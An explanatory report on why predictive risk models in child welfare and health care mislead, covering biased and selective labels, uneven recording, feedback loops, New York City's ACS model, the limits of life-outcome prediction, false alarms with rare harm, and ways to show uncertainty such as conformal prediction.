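Training the model to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those above the automatic enrolment cut-off. The new model predicted spending less well, which matters only to the extent that the programme exists to cut spending. Doctors could enrol patients below the cut-off, but they had corrected only a small part of the original bias.

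The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a new label that mixed health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias, and they are right in their case, where the hospital had blood tests and diagnoses to compare with the bills. No laboratory test detects neglect, so a child welfare agency has more trouble finding a better label, or even discovering that it needs one.

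### Outcomes that nobody looked for

A label is selective when an earlier decision determines who has one. Developers trained Allegheny County's 2019 model on children whom the county had investigated, but the county uses the model's score on referrals it may dismiss without investigating. Dismissing a referral also changes the outcome, because a judge is much less likely to remove a child from home if no investigator has visited.

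Suppose 100 referrals look identical on file. The screener hears something alarming in 40 of the calls and sends an investigator, and judges later remove 12 of these children, or 30%. If the county had investigated the other 60 as well, judges would have removed three more, so the true rate for referrals with this file is 15%. But the model is trained only on the 40 that were investigated, so it learns a rate of 30%. It will predict 30% for the next family with the same file, however mild the call.

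As with the support service, statisticians can adjust only for recorded information, and the database does not include the tone of a call. The direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the referrals that screeners would dismiss. This would provide the missing outcomes, but investigators would have to visit families whom nobody had reason to suspect.

### Equal harm, unequal records

Records can also cover some groups more fully than others. A county's data warehouse may show that a mother was treated for depression if she went to a publicly funded clinic, but not if she paid a private therapist. Families who use shelters, benefits offices and public clinics also meet more staff who might report them. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that ACS, New York City's child welfare agency, has offices in some neighbourhoods and not others, and that closer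 surveillance of some areas skews the data.

Suppose harm is equally common in two groups of 10,000 families. Agencies have more contact with group A than group B, so they record 60% of the cases in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families in which a child comes to harm | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Cases that agencies record | 600 (6%) | 300 (3%) |
| Cases that agencies miss | 400 | 700 |

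A model trained on these labels will rate group A as twice as risky. It can do this without data on group membership if it has a variable that tracks it, such as neighbourhood. An agency that visits the highest-scoring families first will concentrate on group A, although most of the children it has overlooked are in group B.

More records of the same kind reduce random variation but don't correct the error from missed cases. With 10,000 families, chance alone would usually leave the recorded rate in group A within half a percentage point of 6%. With a million, it would usually be within a twentieth of a point. The estimate doesn't move towards 10% in either case, because the agencies miss the same share of cases however many families they have on file.

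Testing the model on held-back records does not expose the problem either. Suppose the test set has 2,000 families from each group. The model predicts 120 cases in group A and 60 in group B, and the records contain exactly those numbers, so its calibration looks perfect. A model that gave every family the true risk of 10% would predict 200 cases in each group and fail the test. The faulty model would also have an AUC of about 59% against the recorded cases. Against actual harm, its AUC would be 50%, no better than chance, because harm is equally common in both groups.

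The records cannot establish that recording is uneven. Suppose they label 6% of one group and 3% of another. Those figures could arise if the true rates were 6% and 3% and agencies found every case, or if the true rates were 10% and 5% and agencies found 60% of cases in both groups. Critics and defenders of a child welfare model can therefore look at the same racial gap and disagree about its cause. Settling the question requires a measure of harm that does not depend on what the agency notices.

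### Predictions that shape the next data

Once an agency acts on a model, its decisions affect the records that developers use to train the next version. Suppose the agency in the example moves investigators from group B to group A because the scores are higher there. It now finds 70% of group A's cases and 20% of group B's. The new labels show case rates of 7% and 2%, so the retrained model rates group A three and a half times as risky as group B, though the families have not changed.

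Feedback can also lower risk estimates. If the agency gives useful help to families with high scores, fewer of their children come to harm, and the next model may underestimate the risk to similar families, much as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. An agency that sees only the new labels cannot easily distinguish the effects of extra detection from those of prevention, and both may happen at once.

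Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls risk algorithms self-fulfilling prophecies for a slightly different reason. Defector quotes him arguing that if an investigator mistakes a family's poverty for neglect, the family will probably still be poor a year later and another investigator may make the same mistake. A model that predicted the second finding would appear successful. This can happen without any influence from the model if both investigators treat poverty as a proxy for neglect, but a score that prompted the second investigation would make the problem worse.

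Few researchers have traced these loops in a working child welfare system. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (2022) explored what would happen if the state adopted a model to judge which young people need care. It found evidence that the model might not improve racial equity or reduce the number in care, though this result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

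### New York City's model

ACS has used a model to predict severe harm to children since May 2018. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes an early version, which ACS built from the records of about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. It predicted whether a child would have a substantiated allegation of severe harm within two years, as 5.7% of the children did. The roughly 200 predictors included the child's race.

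The Markup later obtained an internal audit of the model through a public records request. The audited version had 279 variables. It did not use race explicitly, but it used the family's borough, zoning area and community district, and the auditors acknowledged that geography may act as a partial proxy for race. Other variables were the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, earlier injuries, and the number of calls about the child and their length in minutes. A malicious caller could affect several of these variables as easily as a worried teacher could.

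A high score leads to a "quality assurance" review. A senior specialist examines the investigation and may direct the investigators to interview more people, consult lawyers or refer the family to services. ACS does not tell the families, their lawyers or the caseworkers that the algorithm picked the case. The auditors found that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", and that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is rare. In a comparison that relied on the same records, they also found that the model predicted which past cases ended in harm better than the agency's earlier rules, such as choosing cases with a child under one or a caretaker who used drugs.

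The city's latest annual disclosure, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), describes a retrained ACS model that predicts substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. This label is a better choice than removal or a finding of any kind because it excludes neglect, the allegation that investigators most easily confuse with poverty. Reviewers examine about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year. ACS says that neither they nor the investigators see the scores, that the tool is not used for any other decision about a family, and that the inputs now come only from its own administrative data. The entry does not list the variables, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 279 remain.

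All four faults can still affect the new version. Substantiated abuse is a proxy for abuse. ACS trained the model only on closed investigations, which is less of a problem than in Allegheny County because the model also scores only children with open cases. But the label is still selective, because a child in the training data counts as harmed only if somebody reported the family again and an investigator confirmed the allegation. Uneven reporting affects both the family's recorded history and its recorded outcome. Feedback is also possible, since the training records run from 2012 to 2022 and the first version came into use in 2018. Some of the new model's labels therefore come from cases that the old model selected for extra scrutiny. The effect may be small, since only about 6% of investigations are under review, but ACS has not published an estimate.

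The test data have the same weakness as the worked example. ACS trained the model on 815,284 observations and tested it on 205,241 from the same closed investigations and almost the same years. For two of its other models, the agency states that no family appears in both the training and test sets, but it does not say so for this one. Siblings appearing in both sets had inflated the first Allegheny results.

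Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias. She said that the agency combines current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and audits whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups. These are sensible checks for some faults, such as a model that works well only for the largest group, but they would not catch uneven recording. The faulty model in the worked example uses current data and matches both groups' records perfectly.

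Kaufman also said that ACS had not studied how the extra review affects a case, and that designing an experiment to test this would not be feasible. That is doubtful, because the unit already leaves some 47,000 investigations a year without a review. It could choose at random which cases with scores close to the cut-off to review and compare the outcomes, without reviewing fewer families.

Outside scrutiny remains limited. The state comptroller found in August 2026 that the city still relies on agencies to report their own tools and still has no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new city office to assess the risks of such tools and take public complaints was due by June. City Hall said in July that it had budgeted six posts for the office, but it has announced nothing further about the office's work.

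### What people say about themselves

Health and care files also contain people's own accounts of their moods, habits and circumstances. These can fill gaps in official records, since a depressed patient knows things about her week that no agency does. Their completeness and accuracy depend on whether somebody asks, how the patient understands the question and what she expects to happen if she answers honestly.

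The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, asks about nine symptoms over the past two weeks and adds the answers into a score from 0 to 27. Suppose 100 patients start treatment with an average score of 16, and after two months 60 of them return and average 8. A model trained only on records with both scores would learn that scores fall by half. But the completed forms are not enough to determine the true average, which would be 11.2 if the other 40 patients still averaged 16, and could be below 8 if they stayed away because they felt well.

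Disclosing alcohol or drug use can have harmful consequences. A mother who uses opioids, for example, may fear that her doctor will call child protection if she mentions it. Seeking help also creates a record. Karlena Hamblin, a mother in Brooklyn, told The Markup that she checked herself into a psychiatric ward with symptoms of postpartum depression while her sister looked after her baby. Summaries of her later meetings with ACS, the city's child protection agency, note a history of mental illness. A mother who was just as ill but stayed at home might have no such entry and so appear to pose less risk.

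Observations by professionals are not always more reliable. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the developers of the Allegheny tool, said in the CELCIS webinar that notes by different caseworkers who visit the same family sometimes contradict each other, with one seeing signs of substance use or mental illness and another recording that there are none. Her team's tools usually leave out such notes and use only structured fields, such as earlier findings of abuse. That avoids some noise, but those fields also reflect somebody's judgement.

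Social needs, such as hunger or unstable housing, often go unrecorded because nobody asks about them. For example, a clinic with 1,000 patients might ask 250 of them, mostly people who seem to be struggling, whether they can afford food, and 100 might say they cannot. An analyst would find that 10% of patients cannot afford food if she assumed that everyone the clinic didn't ask can, or 40% if she counted only the patients it asked. Even if everyone answered truthfully, the real rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all of the other 750 patients can afford food, to 85%, if none of them can.

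A model can use a blank answer as a predictor, because clinicians' worries influence whom they ask. This may improve accuracy as long as clinicians keep asking the same sort of patient. If the clinic starts to ask everyone, a recorded answer no longer signals a clinician's concern, and the model's predictions go wrong even though the patients are the same.

### The developers' replies

One good answer to these objections is that developers can check a score against records from outside the agency. Vaithianathan and colleagues did this with hospital data in Pittsburgh and found that children with high Allegheny scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. Caseworkers do not decide whether a child is injured, so this is evidence that the score measures something besides the county's own practices.

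It is weaker evidence that the score treats groups fairly. A score can rank children usefully overall and still be too high for every family in a heavily watched neighbourhood. Obermeyer and colleagues used a sharper test, which compares groups at the same score on an outcome measured separately. In the worked example, suppose hospitals detect 20% of the harm in both groups. They would record it in 2% of families in each, and the supposed double risk in group A would disappear. But if hospital staff also look harder at group A and detect 20% of the harm there and 10% in group B, they would record it in 2% and 1% of families, and the outside check would appear to confirm the false double risk.

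The developers also answer that practitioners rely on the same flawed records. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who works with Vaithianathan, told the webinar that their algorithms use only data that the community already allows caseworkers to see. A caseworker who sees that there were five earlier reports can be misled by them just as a model can, and she may add her own prejudices. Vaithianathan noted that agencies have used paper risk assessments for 20 years and hardly anyone has questioned their bias. A score with known inputs is at least easier to audit than a caseworker's impression, and the manufacturer in the Obermeyer study could reduce its program's bias by changing one label.

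This is a fair defence against critics who compare a model with an unbiased human, but it does not make a model equivalent to a caseworker. A caseworker who visits the family can discover that three of the five reports came from the same angry ex-partner, while the model has only the count. A model also makes the same mistake in every office that uses it, while caseworkers make different mistakes from one another. Joanna Redden of Western University, who studies why governments abandon such systems, warned in the webinar that faster processing can also speed up discrimination. She added that an agency can give workers quicker access to a family's history without attaching a risk score.

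Putnam-Hornstein also argued that much depends on how an agency uses the model, since the aim is to change what happens to a family. A score that is too high can have opposite consequences in different settings. A patient gets a nurse she may not need, while a parent may face another round of interviews with her child's teachers and relatives.

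## How well can a person's future be predicted?

Even if every label in an agency's records were correct and the records covered all neighbourhoods equally well, its model would still have to predict what will happen to particular people. Several groups of researchers have tested how well anyone can do this, often using data that social scientists collected for research, which avoid many of the faults in agency files. Complex models usually predicted only a little better than very simple ones.

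### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and the children, tested the children's vocabulary and observed their homes. In 2017 the study had collected its age-15 data but had not yet released them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used the delay to run a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave each team 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The teams had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

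The six outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA, from 1 to 4), the child's perseverance or "grit", whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

The organisers reported the results as R², which compares a model's errors with the errors of somebody who knows only the average:

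R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

If three children have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4, guessing the average of 3 for each gives errors of 1, 0 and 1, and the squared errors add up to 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 is off by half a point each time, so its squared errors add up to 0.75 and its R² is 1 − 0.75/2, or about 0.63. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

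The best models in the Challenge had an R² of about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, the best GPA model's R² of 0.19 means its typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average (the square root of 0.81 is 0.9). If guessing the average missed by 0.70 grade points, the best model would miss by 0.63.

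The organisers also built a benchmark from just four variables chosen by an expert on families. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This benchmark was only slightly less accurate than the best of the 160 entries and beat many of them.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They also did badly on the same families, namely those that had been evicted or had a child with unusually high or low grades. This is a problem for social care agencies, which most want to find the unusual cases.

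Six outcomes are not many, and the organisers might have picked hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model was no better than guessing the average.

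Some outcomes were much more predictable. For each one, the researchers also fitted a model with a single variable, which a program picked automatically.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the selected model | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
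| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly, so one earlier fact helps a lot in predicting them. Height looks like an exception because the single variable used to predict it was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two-variable model also reached 0.62.

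An agency's model might do better than this, because it may have records on far more people and need to look ahead only weeks or months. Cantrell and colleagues used data from about 2,100 families to predict six years ahead. The agency's model might also do worse, because agency files hold less about each person and the model has to make predictions about next year's families, whose circumstances may have changed. The researchers ask agencies to compare the accuracy of their own models with that of a simple one.

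### Why the models missed

Sociologists interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had overlooked (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They chose many of the families because the child's grades were far above or below the best model's prediction.

A survey at age nine could not have recorded the later events that disrupted Bella's and Charles's schooling (the names are pseudonyms). Bella had a happy childhood, and her parents were married with steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella started fighting at school and eventually dropped out. Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because in the term the later survey asked about, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his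 mother banned him from the basement.

The survey also missed facts that were already true when the children were nine. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Lola's GPA was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police or threw her out. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

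These explanations come from people who already knew the outcome, and families can nearly always find a reason for a bad year at school. The team did not tell the main interviewer each child's grades, which reduces the risk of leading questions but does not remove hindsight from the answers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of things models miss than of how often each one matters.

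The researchers divide a model's error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the facts on file and f(X) the prediction, then

average squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the "irreducible error", which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical files. The other term is the "learning error", the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose 100 children have identical files, and half will get a GPA of 2 and half a GPA of 4. The best possible prediction is 3, which is wrong by one point for every child, so the irreducible error is 1. If a model predicts 3.3 instead, its average squared error is 1.09, and the extra 0.09 is learning error.

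Better algorithms and more cases reduce only the learning error. With records of a million such children, the model would still predict 3 and be wrong by a point every time. To reduce that error, the developer needs a new fact that separates the children who will get a 2 from those who will get a 4. The error is "irreducible" only with these variables. A survey question about Lola's neighbour might have made some of it reducible, but nobody could have removed Bella's share in advance.

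Adding variables can lower the irreducible error, but it can also raise the learning error because the model has more weights to estimate from the same data. A model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 weights, and the Challenge provided outcomes for 2,121 families. The total error may therefore rise or fall.

A social worker who reads only the file faces the same limit. If she had called the school after Bella's father died, she would have had a different and easier prediction to make.

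### Whole populations and language models

A Dutch competition tested whether predictions would improve with data on more than 4,242 families and methods newer than those of 2017. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report that 147 researchers took part in predicting who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering about six million residents aged 18 to 45, with the outcomes of four million for training. Others used a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data.

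The organisers scored the entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that come true, with sensitivity, the share of actual events that the model predicts. F1 is low if either is low.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
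| F1 of a model using only stated intentions | not available | 0.64 |

The best models scored three times as high on F1 as a simple model that used a few facts such as age, partnership and existing children. The improvement is real, but this comparison somewhat overstates it. The simple model predicted a birth only when it put the chance above 50%, which it would rarely do for an event that happens to 15% of people, while several teams tuned their cut-offs to get the best F1.

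Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's F1 score. But when the researchers tested both winning models on the same people, the register model still had the larger error, despite using four million official records. A single survey question about whether and when people intended to have a child, which the official records lacked, accounted for much of the difference.

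This should encourage a doctor more than a child protection agency, because few parents would tell an investigator that they expected to hurt their child.

More data and newer methods helped less than their supporters might have hoped. The register model improved little beyond about 100,000 training cases. One team adapted life2vec, which uses the same kind of model as modern language software and was originally trained on the life events of six million Danes. Another wrote out people's histories as text and trained a large language model on them. Both reached an F1 of 0.57, just below the winning entry, which used an established method based on decision trees.

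Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated couples who wanted a child, with the month of conception and whether the pregnancy lasted determined by chance, and added some accidental pregnancies. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership and true intentions could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on data like the survey's. The best real model scored well below this range, at 0.76. Better data might close some of the gap, but how much is unknown because the simulation left out redundancies, break-ups and other bad luck.

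Language models have done better elsewhere. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey to predict the next event in each life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0%. When the next event was death, it predicted this 29.8% of the time, nearly three times as often as the next-best method.

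The large gain is therefore in timing. Some events also follow almost automatically from the one before, as the end of military service follows its start. Guessing the next event is a different task from predicting which of 10,000 children will be harmed in the next two years, when most of them will not be.

Free text may also contain facts that tick-box surveys leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were about as good as or better than those from genetic data or expert judgement. A child's essay is direct evidence of how well she writes and reasons, so this success is not surprising, but it does suggest that the right new source of data can reduce error that looked irreducible. The paper cautions that the schooling of one British generation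 may not resemble that of children today.

### Models that fail on new cases

A model may predict well for the patients it was tested on and fail for others. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined this using five randomised, multicentre trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia and two common methods, one based on regression and the other on decision trees (summarised by 2 Minute Medicine). The models were accurate within the trial they were trained on. On other trials they did no better than chance, according to the University of Cologne, where some of the researchers work. Pooling several trials to predict the results of another did not help.

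Patients in one trial share entry criteria, clinics and a way of measuring symptoms. A model can rely on patterns peculiar to that trial and still pass a test on patients held back from training, because the same patterns hold for them. In *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud told PsychiatryOnline that models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved. The study covers one illness and one class of drugs, so other clinical models may not fail in the same way, but it shows that a good result from one trial gives a hospital elsewhere little reason to trust a model.

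Predictive models also failed in English children's services, even in the areas that supplied the data. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, spent 18 months building models with four local authorities and published the results in September 2020. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports that the models predicted eight outcomes, each concerning whether a case would escalate after a point where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene and how much. Some versions used the text of reports and assessments as well as the usual coded fields.

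The team decided beforehand that a model would count as successful if its "average precision" reached 65%. To calculate this figure, an analyst ranks the cases by score and works down the list. At each case that escalated, she notes the share of cases so far that escalated, then averages these shares. No model reached 65%. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and when they flagged a child, they were wrong about six times in ten.

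A fixed threshold is harder to reach for rare outcomes, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the outcome's frequency. If 5% of cases escalate, a model with an average precision of 30% is about six times better than random and still misses the threshold. But the team's practical concern was that a social worker who sees no flag may look less closely. These models would have left most of the children at risk unflagged. Michael Sanders, who ran the centre and co-wrote the report, told Community Care (*‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*) that it was time for the sector "to stop and reflect". He said it was now up to anyone who claimed such models worked to publish the evidence.

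### Rare harm and false alarms

A much better model can still be wrong about most of the children it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 children will come to serious harm. A model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 160 of them. If its specificity, the share of the other children it does not flag, is 90%, it also flags 980 of the other 9,800. About 86% of the 1,140 children it flags would therefore not come to serious harm.

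| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will come to serious harm | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Will not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are correct, and the model misses 40 children who come to harm. Most flags are wrong because there are 49 unharmed children for every child who comes to harm, so a 10% error rate among the unharmed produces 980 false flags. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 98.4%. The same arithmetic underlies the New York City auditors' remark that the city's predictions of severe harm were more likely to be wrong than right.

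The percentage of correct predictions is misleading. This model is correct for 8,980 children, or 90%. A model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98%, even though it would protect no one.

Two American agencies stopped using predictive models that had performed poorly. In the mid-2010s Los Angeles County tested a model called AURA on past cases, and more than 95% of its flags were false alarms. The county dropped it and now uses a different system. The Chicago Tribune reported in December 2017 that a program in Illinois called Rapid Safety Feedback had rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. If those figures had been calibrated, about 3,600 of these children would have died or been badly hurt. The program had also given no such warning about some of the children who did die, and the state's child welfare department ended the contract.

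AURA's false alarms are roughly what the table suggests for an even rarer outcome. The Illinois program had the further fault of presenting its scores as near-certainties. A caseworker who reads "14%" knows that the child is probably safe, but one who reads "90%" is led to think the child is probably in danger, and she may stop believing the program after repeated false alarms.

### What modest accuracy is good for

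The model in the table would still be useful to a manager with too few experienced staff. If she can arrange 1,140 early visits, she will reach about 23 of the 200 children who come to harm by picking families at random, and 160 by using the model. A flagged child is seven times as likely to come to harm as the average child, and about 30 times as likely as an unflagged child.

A model with a very low R² can still rank families usefully by risk. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes that differ in frequency. It reports that eviction affected 6% of families in the Challenge's training data and job loss affected 21%. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a model picks out 200 families that include 30 of those 60. A housing charity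 that could help only 200 families would reach 30 of those facing eviction by using the model, compared with an average of 12 by choosing at random. Yet if the model predicts the true eviction rate for each group, 15% for the 200 families and 3.75% for the rest, its R² is only about 0.04.

The models' low accuracy in the Challenge is a reason not to treat a model's score as a forecast about one family, but the models could still be useful for setting priorities. The charity may not need a complex model, though, since a rule such as "families already behind with the rent" might pick out the same people. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats simple ones and human experts in their own setting, and whether any improvement is worth its cost.

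Totals are easier to predict than individual outcomes. A council may be able to forecast how many children will need foster homes next year without knowing which ones, because much of the luck in individual lives averages out. It can use that forecast to recruit carers without scoring individual families.

For decisions about individuals, the accuracy an agency needs depends on what it does to the people it flags. If 14% of the children in 1,140 flagged families would come to serious harm, an experienced worker who rings every family to offer help will make 980 calls that prevent no serious harm, though some of those families may be glad of the help. If the agency removed the children instead, it would take 980 children from their homes who would have come to no serious harm. An agency can also update its list as it learns more. Bella's family would have been near the bottom of the list when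 she was nine, but an update after her father's death could have moved her up.

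## How can a tool build a list of options and show its uncertainty?

Doctors and social workers have to act even when predictions are weak, so a tool should show them how weak a prediction is. If an option list gives each drug only a single figure, they can't tell whether the first drug is much better than the second or just did slightly better in the data by chance. Developers have several ways to build a list and show its uncertainty, and each fails when its assumptions are wrong.

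### A range for each treatment

The most direct method is to estimate each treatment's outcome and put an interval around the estimate. For example, a trial might give each of four antidepressants to 200 patients and count how many stop taking it within eight weeks. The formula for a 95% interval would produce a range containing a drug's true stopping rate in about 95 of 100 such trials.

| Drug | Stopped within eight weeks | 95% interval |
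|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 14% to 26% |
| B | 50 of 200 (25%) | 19% to 31% |
| C | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24% to 36% |
| D | 80 of 200 (40%) | 33% to 47% |

A simple tool would show drugs with overlapping intervals as indistinguishable. It would rank A and B equally, so the patient could choose between them based on side effects, and mark D as worse than both.

The overlap rule is too cautious, though. The intervals for A and C overlap between 24% and 26%, but the difference between the two drugs is 10 points, with an interval of about 2 to 18, so the trial favours A. A better tool calculates an interval for the difference between each pair of drugs. For A and B, this interval runs from 3 points in B's favour to 13 points in A's. The tool can reasonably show A and B as tied, but the trial has not established that they are equally good.

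These intervals account only for chance. In the earlier family support example, confounding made a helpful service look harmful. The 95% interval for its apparent effect runs from 9 to 20 points of added risk, although the service actually cut the risk by 7 points.

Developers who use records to train a tool to recommend treatments often have no simple formula for an uncertainty interval, so they train several models and measure how much the models disagree. Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) did this for ovarian cancer in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*. Five networks each estimate the long-term benefit of every treatment, and the tool ranks treatments by the average estimate. It also divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by their average, and flags the case for a clinician's review if the result exceeds about 0.2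 for any treatment. For example, estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 give 0.07, which is low enough to proceed, while estimates of 4, 6, 7, 10 and 13 give 0.44, which is high enough to require review.

When the researchers replayed test cases from a set of 587 patients, the tool flagged about 40% for review. No clinician took part, because another model supplied the "expert" answers. The review rule uses the treatment on which the tool's five networks disagree most, so disagreement about a drug that nobody would choose can trigger a review. Agreement among the networks is weak reassurance because they all learned from the same records. The researchers try to reduce bias from recorded differences between patients, but acknowledge that bias from unrecorded differences remains.

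### Equally accurate models, different answers

Disagreement between models matters even to an agency that uses only one. Several models can be equally accurate overall but give the same person different scores, which researchers call model multiplicity. For example, two models might each classify 80 of 100 families correctly as high or low risk. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 20 families, but disagree about 40 families if their errors don't overlap. The classification of those 40 then depends on which model the developer happened to keep. In Allegheny County, two equally accurate models could score the same referral 17 and 18, and only the 18 would trigger the high-risk protocol.

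In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. Jev and Clef, two models that pick from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability to each, both got about 92% or 93% right, but they mostly missed different questions. On 52 harder diagnostic cases, the language model GPT-6 Sol was equally accurate in three identical runs, but its answers to six of the cases changed between runs.

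A developer could train a dozen equally accurate models and show the practitioner the range of their scores, perhaps "12 to 18" instead of 15. A wide range means the score depends heavily on arbitrary choices the developer made in building the model. A narrow range is less informative, because models trained on the same faulty label can all be wrong in the same way.

### Conformal prediction

A tool can also show its uncertainty by varying the length of the list, offering few options when the case is clear and more when it is not. Conformal prediction does this with any model that gives each option a probability, even a badly calibrated one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a set of past "calibration" cases that the developers did not use in training.

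1. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose α, the share of cases in which the list may miss the label. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
3. For a new patient, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

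With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the tool keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient whose four possible drugs have probabilities of 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09, it lists the first three. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, it lists only the first.

The method guarantees that

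P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the patient's data, Y the label and C(X) the list. In the example, the list contains the label at least 90% of the time. This holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have the lowest score of all 100 patients, the highest or any in between. She therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her label is on the list. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It fails if, for example, a hospital calibrates the tool on last year's patients and then begins to admit sicker ones.

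For treatment decisions, the main weakness is that the label may not be the best treatment. If developers trained the model on prescriptions, Y is only the drug the doctor prescribed. Suppose local doctors give 95% of patients one of two familiar drugs. A list of those two would meet the 90% guarantee even if a third drug would have suited half of the patients better. The method is better suited to diagnosis, where a biopsy may later establish the right answer.

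The 90% is also an average over patients. Among 1,000 patients, the lists might include the right diagnosis for 873 of the 900 with common conditions (97%) and only 27 of the 100 with rare ones (27%). Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple method tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases in each. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized". It does not mean that a particular patient's list has a 90% chance of including the right diagnosis.

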